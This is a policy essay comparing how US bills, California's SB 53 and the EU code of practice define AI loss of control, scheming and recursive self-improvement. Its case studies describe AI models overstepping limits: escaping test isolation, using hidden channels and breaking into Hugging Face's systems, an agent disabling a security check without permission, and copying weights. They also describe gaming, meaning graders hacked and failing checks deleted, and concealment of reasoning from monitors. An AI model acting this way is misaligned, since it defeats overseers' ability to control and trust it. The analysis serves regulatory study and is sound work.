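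The phrase's vagueness does limited harm in the AI Act because the Act's heavier duties depend on other tests, such as whether an employer uses the system to screen job applicants or how much compute went into training a model. But the phrase can't distinguish a program that fixes bugs overnight from a dangerous agent, so it would fail if a legislature copied it into a law on loss of control and relied on it to make that distinction.

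### Why a general-purpose model is harder to define

Lundgren and Wood quote the engineer Panos Antsaklis, who holds that autonomy always relates to certain goals. A car's software has one goal, and engineers can list the parts of driving and say which the person still does. A general-purpose model may draft a letter, repair a server and plan an experiment. The human act that matters for the letter is reading it before it goes out. For the server, it may be approving each command, and for the experiment, deciding whether to run it. A statute that names only one of these acts will miss the others, and a statute that names none will end up close to the AI Act's phrase.

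The degree of autonomy also depends on the software around the model. The same model can answer one question in a chat window or work for two days inside an agent program that gives it tools and passwords. A carmaker fixes the level of driving automation when it designs the car, whereas a customer can often make an agent more independent by turning off requests for approval. A definition based on the model has to cover whatever customers might later build around it, while one based on the finished product may apply too late, as would one limited to products on the market.

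Numbered levels for AI don't solve this by themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes five levels, from systems that only answer prompts (Level 0) to systems that can acquire resources, start other agents or modify their own deployment (Level 4). Systems at Levels 3 and 4 would tend to go into the most restricted tier of access. The scale looks like J3016 but has no equivalent of the driving task or the operational design domain. Read literally, Level 4 could include a routine AI system that rents extra cloud servers when a website gets busy. Level 3 applies to systems that act for "extended periods", which might mean an hour or a month.

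A drafter could define an AI agent's setting by its permissions, such as the accounts it can use, the money it can spend, and whether it can alter the software that monitors it. A company can list these before the agent starts work, and an inspector can check the list, much as a carmaker states the roads and weather its automated driving system can handle. But the list shows only the access the company meant to give, and an agent could gain more, for example by finding a stolen password.

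A definition can also name an act that would matter in any task. The underwater entry names choosing a course, which is part of surveying a seabed, inspecting a pipeline and hunting for mines. A definition for AI could name acts such as copying the model to an outside computer or blocking a shutdown, as some bills on loss of control do. It would then cover those acts when no human had permitted them. The American export exception for hacking tools also depends on whether permission is missing.

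## How do AI laws and bills define loss of control, and what would their words cover?

Drafters who want to define loss of control by naming acts have no engineering standard like J3016 to borrow. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it, or on the best warning signs. American legislators and a group of European experts have each written their own wording, with very different legal consequences:

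- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would make large AI companies report every "covered incident" within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to restrict the system or shut it down.
- S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Energy Department test advanced systems to learn how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident". It was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).
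- California's SB 53 is in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI legislation, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it to help companies meet the AI Act's binding duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

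### What the definitions are made of

The definitions combine three kinds of element: what the system does, what somebody intended, and what harm followed.

| Text | Conduct | Intention | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Interfering with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, changing safety restrictions, reaching its own weights | Pursuing a goal the developer or operator did not intend | Required for one of four kinds of incident |
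| S. 2938 | Disobeying instructions, breaking rules, exceeding the intended scope, subverting oversight | Pursuing unintended goals, deceiving designers or operators | Required for one of seven kinds of scenario |
| SB 53 (incidents) | Escape or theft of weights, loss of control, subverting monitoring | Using deceptive techniques | Death or injury in most cases |
| EU code (incidents) | Cyberattacks, copying of weights | None | Serious disruption, breach or injury |

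Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident is any of the following, if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults):

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
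- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In the bill's loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces these examples, so pursuing other unintended goals would also count.

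S. 2938 has a longer list and no general test. A system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it does any one of seven things. Six of them are:

- behaving contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that its designers or operators set
- altering operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operating beyond its intended scope
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones
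- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

The seventh covers a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might infer from "otherwise" that the first six must be harmful too, but the grammar doesn't require that reading. Without a harm requirement, the definition could cover a chatbot that answers in French after being told to use English, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions.

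The bill treats "scheming behavior" as a separate kind of adverse incident. The term means behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. An attempt at any adverse incident also counts as one.

S. 2938 imposes no report, fine or shutdown because of a loss-of-control scenario, so its breadth is less of a burden on companies than the Kill Switch Act's would be. Its breadth would instead make the Energy Department's tests less useful. The department would have to estimate how likely each system is to do something that nearly every model does in ordinary use. The estimates would all be close to 100%, which would not help Congress tell a dangerous model from one that merely makes mistakes.

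The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", far more narrowly than the White House's naming order, under which a spam filter qualifies. An AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can let software operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
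3. It can let software "potentially exhibit" an ability to change or improve itself so that it "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", at a grave and unprecedented risk to humanity.

Some AI agents already meet the first condition, at least on software projects. Whether one meets the second depends on how an official divides human work into domains. The third contains so many qualifiers ("potentially", "could", "plausibly") that it is hard to say what evidence would rule a system out. The department would use the definition to advise Congress on how close tested systems are to superintelligence and on what to do about it, including possible nationalisation. Meeting the definition would not place a duty on any company. The vagueness matters little for advice, but legislators who copied the definition into a ban would leave judges to decide most of what the ban covers.

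SB 53 has two linked definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Developers have to plan for this risk. The duty to report depends on the "critical safety incident", which is any of:

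- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

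SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". This matters less than it otherwise would, because the requirement of death or injury is the main limit on what the provision covers.

Providers that follow the EU code must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code describes that risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists capabilities that may contribute to it, such as evading human oversight and self-replication. Its incident rules depend on events rather than capabilities. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious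 harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", and evading oversight in pursuit of a goal is only one example. An official can check for this by comparing a model's statements with the facts, whereas the American bills would require evidence of the model's goals or intentions. But the code's definition also covers a model that confidently invents legal citations, which few people would call a loss of control.

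### Four cases

The table applies each text to four cases, leaving aside the tests of compute and revenue that decide which companies and models are covered.

| Case | Kill Switch Act | S. 2938 | SB 53 report | EU code report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models under test break into another company's systems | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, within five days |
| A coding agent changes a safety setting without permission | Arguably yes | Yes | Only if someone is hurt | Only if serious harm follows |
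| A model games its grader | Yes, outside tests | Yes | No | No |
| A model copies its own weights on a criminal's orders | Depends on who counts as an "operator" | Probably yes | Only if someone is hurt | Yes, within five days |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, without some of its usual safeguards, and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation, shared information through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials,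 but saw no evidence of tampering with its public models.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) lists the break-in as one of two recent incidents whose problems the bill addresses. But the break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it in words close to those of the bill's exclusion, calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

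The sponsors could reply that "outside of" refers to a place, and the models damaged Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of the test. They could also say that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which the models had left. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment. The benchmark had set tasks and automatic scoring, so it was structured testing on any ordinary reading, and it was still running when the models broke in. A company facing penalties of up to $2 million a day would make that argument and would probably win.

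The exclusion would also treat related events differently. Earlier versions of the same behaviour, including unapproved internet access, appeared in May and June while OpenAI was training the models. Because training isn't testing, the bill would cover the milder behaviour in May but not the break-in in July.

The text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The drafters therefore can't have written the exclusion with this case in mind, and the sponsors seem not to have revised it before introducing the bill on 23 July. Their announcement refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", so they were probably thinking of products that customers were already using.

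Some exclusion for test results is necessary because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If every such result led to a federal report and a possible shutdown order, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

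SB 53 handles this better because its exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on assigned targets, so the exclusion would not cover a model that deceived OpenAI itself. The Kill Switch Act could come close to the same result if it required both red-teaming and other structured testing to stay inside a controlled environment.

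California's exclusion did not affect the outcome. The state found that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the law's compute threshold, but the definition of an incident would be enough to explain the finding. Nobody reported a death or an injury. The deception clause does not require an injury, and the models' use of hidden channels and other people's credentials might count as deceptive techniques. But someone would still have to show that the models used these techniques "against the frontier developer" and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would not have settled either question.

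It is also unclear whether a definition based on goals would cover this case. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the exercises, and they were trying to do so. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and going to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". On that account, the goal was the intended one and only the means were wrong. The company's August report described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and noted that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access that might be useful to the group. A prosecutor could cite the August report to argue that the definition was met, and a defence lawyer could cite the July statement to dispute it.

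S. 2938 avoids this difficulty because breaking a rule or exceeding the intended scope is enough, and the bill has no exclusion for tests. The EU code also avoids it, because it names cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and asks signatories to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Neither the models' motives nor the fact that the incident happened during a test would matter.

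### A coding agent and a cheating student

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a stalled software update, and the agent, without permission, switches off a security check that is blocking the update. The programmer notices an hour later and turns the check back on.

Whether the agent caused a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act depends on the phrase "including with respect to any of the following", which introduces the four examples. If each example is a loss of control in itself, the agent caused one by altering a safety restriction without authorisation. If the examples only illustrate the pursuit of unintended goals, the company can argue that the agent's goal, a working update, was what the programmer wanted. The bill also doesn't limit "safety restrictions" to those that govern the AI, so a setting in a customer's own software might qualify.

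S. 2938 clearly covers the agent, because its list includes altering safety constraints without authorisation. SB 53 and the EU code would cover it only if somebody were harmed. If the software controlled drug doses in a hospital and a patient died, both would probably apply.

Reward hacking is an even more ordinary kind of misbehaviour. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes finds a way to earn the reward without doing the work. OpenAI's August report uses an old example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The program pursued a goal that its designers did not intend, so the goal clauses of both American bills describe it exactly.

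A company that trains a large model will see such shortcuts constantly. The Kill Switch Act excludes them during tests, but arguably not during training and certainly not in use, when a customer's coding agent may delete a failing check to make its work look finished. Each shortcut outside tests could be a reportable incident. The clause on concealment is just as broad. If a company monitors a model's written reasoning, and the reasoning leaves out a step that affected the answer, the model has arguably concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism.

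Even so, a drafter can't simply exempt reward hacking. OpenAI concluded that agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions were a primary driver of the Hugging Face break-in. The boat and the break-in involve the same kind of unintended goal, but in the break-in the models entered computers they had no right to use. A definition that named unauthorized access, as the EU code names cyberattacks, could leave the boat out.

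### A model that obeys a criminal

A criminal who has built a service on a commercial model instructs the model to break into the developer's servers and copy its own weights to a machine abroad. The model does so, and neither the developer nor a government can then shut down that copy.

Under the Kill Switch Act's general test, this may not be a loss of control, because the goal must be one that the "developer or operator" did not intend, and here the operator intended it. The Act's example about weights has the same weakness, because it depends on the authorisation of the developer or operator, "as the case may be". A court could avoid this absurd result by requiring the developer's permission for access to the developer's own weights, but the wording also allows the other reading.

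The result also depends on who counts as an operator. The bill doesn't define the term, but elsewhere it requires notice to each "operator or user", which implies that the two are different. A criminal who types requests into a chat window is probably a user, so the copying would be a goal that neither the developer nor any operator intended. The same theft could therefore be a covered incident or not, depending on how the thief signed up.

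S. 2938 does better because its conditions refer to rules that "designers or operators" established, so breaking the designer's rule should be enough even if the operator approved. SB 53 covers any unauthorised removal of weights, whoever ordered it, but only if death or bodily injury results. The code covers the copying most clearly. It defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so it applies whether the model or the criminal was in charge.

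A government that receives a report needs to know that a copy is running where nobody responsible can stop it, whether the model left under orders or without instructions. This is true even if the first case could also be prosecuted as theft. Under the Kill Switch Act, control depends on what the system's operator wants, which works only if the operator is honest.

### Would officials act in proportion?

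The bill addresses a real gap, because no federal law requires a developer to keep the ability to stop its system. Lieu argues that the industry is moving from "AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". His office also cites the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026, when the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill would replace such improvisation with a defined power and a right of appeal.

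They also answer complaints about breadth by pointing out that a covered incident does not have to lead to a shutdown. The Secretary "may" issue an order, and it must be for "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A sensible official would not shut down a model because one agent switched off a security check. The bill describes milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version, and it forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days.

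This answers part of the objection, but proportionality limits only the orders, not the duty to report. A company would have to report every covered incident it knew of or risk the daily penalty, and the few reports that mattered could easily get lost among thousands about cheating and disobedience. The forgiveness clause might excuse a late report, but it doesn't take trivial events out of the definition.

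A broad definition also weakens the check on the government. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. If every large model has had one, that condition is always met, and only proportionality restrains an official who wants to punish a company for some other reason. A company has 48 hours to petition against the order, which stays in force during the petition. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails, and the company's next step is a federal appeals court. Lieu's office describes the power as applying to a system that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill contains no such condition.

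The department also could not easily correct the problem. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that a federal agency would set rules for which security incidents are covered. But the bill's annual power to redefine terms applies only to "covered entity" and "covered technology", so the definitions of a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario would stay as Congress wrote them.

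Proportionality doesn't help where the definition is too narrow. If the bill's exclusion for structured testing covers a break-in, the Secretary can't order even a mild response.

### Harm floors

A harm floor is a minimum amount of damage that must occur, or be likely, before a rule applies. It is the simplest way to exclude harmless cases, such as an AI misbehaving in a boat-racing game or a chatbot that won't follow instructions, because a company knows whether anybody died and a judge doesn't have to decide what the system's goal was.

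Anthropic proposed a high threshold for blocking AI models in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model's release only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the release.

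The draft's thresholds apply to harm that a model *could* cause, so nobody would have to die before the government acted. TechSpot missed this when it mocked the numbers, remarking that $999 million and 49 deaths would apparently be fine, a joke that could be made about any fixed figure. The word "could" is hard to apply, because a good enough programming assistant could, through some chain of events, contribute to a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 limits this with the words "foreseeable and material risk", and the draft may do the same, since its language reportedly mirrors California's. Even then, an evaluator would have to predict a rare disaster well enough to convince a judge. A high threshold is reasonable for a power to stop a product, but much less suitable for a duty to report.

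SB 53 has floors for both catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The first concerns the future, but three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. That fits badly with the legislature's finding that timely reports let the government respond when new capabilities "may pose a threat to the public". Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives officials some warning. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and they are a poor substitute for a prompt report that a model has broken into somebody's network.

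The Hugging Face case shows how much time can be lost under such a rule. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access. The break-in came about six weeks later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. A rule that applies only after an injury would have required no report in May or July, while a rule about unauthorised access to outside systems would have applied before the break-in at Hugging Face.

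Waiting for harm before requiring a report is worst when the harm can't be undone. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer can't shut down the stolen copy. The first death might come months later, and investigators would have to trace it back to that copy. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until then. The law's whistleblower protections are broader. California's *Labor Code section 1107* also covers theft of weights that leads to property loss, and it applies to general-purpose models of any size. An employee who assesses these risks may therefore be able to raise an alarm about an event that the company has no duty to report.

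The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, copies California's list of incidents but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control. The theft clause works well without that requirement because investigators can establish whether weights were stolen. The other clause contains only the words "Loss of control of such model", which the bill doesn't define. Without the injury requirement, the phrase might cover anything from an agent loose on the internet to a minor fault, such as a chatbot that keeps apologising.

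The code takes a middle course. Providers must report copied weights and cyberattacks if the breach is "serious", even if there is no victim. Harm to people or property has separate, longer reporting deadlines. Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, need no separate report. They can appear in the data accompanying a report on a real incident, and they may oblige the provider to revise its safety case for the model. "Serious" is a loose word, but an official has more evidence for deciding whether a breach was serious than for deciding what a model's goal was.

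## Can a statute define AI that improves itself?

When a model escapes or blocks a shutdown, an investigator can date the event. AI research done by AI systems may involve no such event, because it looks like an AI company's ordinary work. A drafter has to decide which parts of that work the law should cover.

### From editing a draft to building a successor

Researchers use "self-improvement" for activities that have little in common. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what gets better:

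- An answer. The model drafts a reply, criticises it and rewrites it, and is the same model afterwards.
- The software around the model. An agent edits its own instructions, tools or stored notes and keeps the changes.
- The model's weights. A model writes its own training examples or scores its own attempts, and training on these changes it.
- The test. A system improves the judge or checking program that decides what counts as better.
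- The research. AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and discover algorithms.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the papers by who checks the result. A person may review every change, audit the outcome after an automatic score has picked the changes, or play no part at all. Nearly all the papers describe an automatic score with a human audit. Chen and colleagues think the danger is greatest in loops that no person reviews and that can also rewrite their own standard of success, because those loops are not checked against any fixed outside standard.

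Researchers disagree about how much the word "recursive" narrows the meaning of "self-improvement." *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as requiring only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and improvement. An agent that saves a useful note to its own memory file would arguably meet this definition.

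Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, want more than that. They write each round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and adopts changes. If the same improver runs in every round, X can get better for years without any recursion. The process is recursive only if the improver itself gets better, so that later rounds achieve more than earlier ones. A script that tunes a network's training settings is no better at tuning tomorrow than it is today. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the related technique of searching automatically for network designs in a class called weak self-improvement, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, because its returns diminish inside a fixed framework.

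That distinction fits the harm lawmakers worry about, a loop that speeds itself up, but it is a poor legal test. A new model that writes better code than the last one is also a better tool for building the next one, so almost every release now improves the improver a little.

The word "self" could also create a loophole in a statute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code, because the work can be spread over AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres. The definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 includes software that can change or improve "itself". A company that used one model to build a different one could argue that neither model had changed or improved itself.

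Anthropic has used "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic has not achieved. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the term to any use of AI models to improve the next generation, which AI companies have done for years. A law regulating recursive self-improvement would cover no one today under the report's definition, but every leading laboratory under Amodei's.

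### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) uses the disputed term only in its title. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the bill in August 2026 as H.R. 10180. PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a bill-tracking page, listed no votes on it in September. The bill gives instructions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models by agreement with their developers:

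- NIST must assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their capability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system.
- It may not agree to test a frontier system before release unless the developer promises to disclose, on request, how far AI helped to build that system.
- The test itself must include the system's capability to do AI research and development autonomously.

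The bill defines neither "autonomously" nor "facilitate". To facilitate something is to make it easier, so a program that transcribes a laboratory's meetings without help facilitates AI research. "Autonomously" could mean that nobody approves each step, that nobody sets the goal, or that nobody is involved at all. The research also doesn't have to concern a frontier model, so helping a student train a spam filter counts as development of "an artificial intelligence system".

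Loose wording does little harm in a duty to measure. A tester can give a model fifty research tasks and report how many it finished, how long it worked and what help it needed. Nobody has to decide whether finishing thirty of them counts as "autonomously", and no company pays a fine if it does. The testers can ignore the transcription program. Loose wording even helps, because NIST can replace its tests as models improve without asking Congress to amend the statute.

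If Congress instead used the same words to ban companies from offering any AI system with that capability, most general chatbots would immediately be illegal, since they can write a working script that trains a small image classifier. Prosecutors would have to pick a few offenders out of thousands, and developers couldn't tell from the statute how to make their products lawful. The Commerce Department's 2015 proposal on intrusion software showed that an agency can read broad words broadly, and that proposal would only have required licences, not banned the software.

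The bill's most useful phrase is "without human review", which appears in the list of things a developer might have to disclose. NIST could ask for any measure of AI use that the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. Like the better definitions for cars and submersibles, the phrase specifies what a human did not do. Because the estimate measures degree, officials would learn something important from a rise from 5% to 60% in a year, even if they disputed both figures.

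A statute also needs to define "human review" if officials are to compare companies. One company might count a change as reviewed only if a person read each line, while another might count a monthly audit. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude now reads every proposed code change before it is merged, and human engineers review code as well. Human review can also become less thorough as output grows. Anthropic's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the hours spent on review stayed the same, each line got about an eighth of the attention, and the company could still truthfully report that people reviewed everything.

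A larger weakness than the bill's wording is that the testing agreements are voluntary and the prohibition applies to NIST. A developer that dislikes the disclosure clause can refuse to sign, and NIST would then lose the test as well as the data. That would work against the sponsors' aim, which is to stop Washington from "flying blind", as Whitesides put it in his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

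### Amodei's speed limit

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a law would need to define that capability. On 30 November Amodei also proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside companies, and pacing of the frontier in general.

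The limit is a waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reprints the terms:

1. A developer produces a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities".
2. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models.
3. A qualified agency may lengthen the period substantially.

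The proposal aims to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors in a chain, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may be able to do this in the near future and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. The proposal puts a pause into every round of the loop, long before the loop is complete, rather than trying to detect that point.

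Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the period, and that it has separately delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

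The waiting period regulates the use of a much stronger model to build the next one. A company can choose which jobs to give its new model, but it can't choose whether the model turns out to be good at AI research, and may not know for weeks. Under a rule about use, the company therefore knows what to stop doing, and an inspector can look for breaches in access permissions and in the logs of which model ran which job. The rule also applies inside the company before any product goes on sale, which is when self-improvement would happen.

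Several of the words remain loose:

- **"Significantly greater."** The quoted terms don't settle whether the comparison is with the developer's own last model or with the best model anywhere. Under Anthropic's phrase, "advances the frontier", a company in third place might never have to wait, however large its own leap. The size of the leap is open as well. In November Anthropic's best unreleased model was about seven points ahead of its best public one on the company's index, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is significant. A developer could also bring in a slightly better model every two weeks, so that no single step was significant. Comparing each model with the one in use six months earlier would close that gap.
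- **"After training."** Developers keep training a model in stages and often have usable versions before the last stage ends. Anthropic's 14 days start when training finishes, so its words don't clearly stop researchers from using an unfinished version the week before.
- **"Research aimed at improving the capabilities."** In April 2026 Anthropic set agents built on Claude a safety problem: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers, against 23% for two human researchers. The aim was safety, but a method that gets more out of a strong model can also make it more capable. A developer could describe a good deal of research in whichever way suited it.
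- **Who must wait.** Anthropic's promise binds Anthropic. The proposed rule says only that the model "cannot be used". If a developer sold a model during the waiting period, a rival could buy access and use it for AI research, unless the statute covered customers as well.

These ambiguities affect how long the rule would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes, "generously", that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it covered only large leaps, the delay would presumably be shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similar delay for a 60-day wait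 and a 37-day delay for a 14-day wait. They use a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates that 14-day waits over six model generations add up to less than three months, and thinks the company should stop altogether. His objection is to the length of the wait, and it would apply much less to a two-year wait, which the same definition could support. Lifland also wants a longer wait, and favours limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. California's December bill on self-improving AI takes that approach. Computing power is easier to measure than the significance of a leap, but somebody still has to separate research from other uses.

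### What the companies promise to watch for

The leading developers already define automated AI research in the voluntary frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards. These include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's framework, also revised in 2025. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds two thresholds that came out of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries.

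| Definition | What the AI can do | How fast progress is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | No test |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
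| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | Contribute more than half the technical staff | No test |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | Reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help | Within about a year |

In the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "Critical" rows, meeting the test in either column is enough. The ability tests cover whether a model can replace people, and a company could in principle apply them as soon as a model is ready. The pace tests cover what has happened to the company, or is about to, and don't specify which model or activity caused it.

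Anthropic has already had to clarify its test for the pace of AI progress. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the rate at which AI improves, and others took it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant the rate, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would produce two years' gain in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would produce a much smaller gain, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

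A statute that referred to AI "accelerating research" could mean any of three measures, which give very different results for Anthropic. The company reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before, and in a March 2026 poll its research staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

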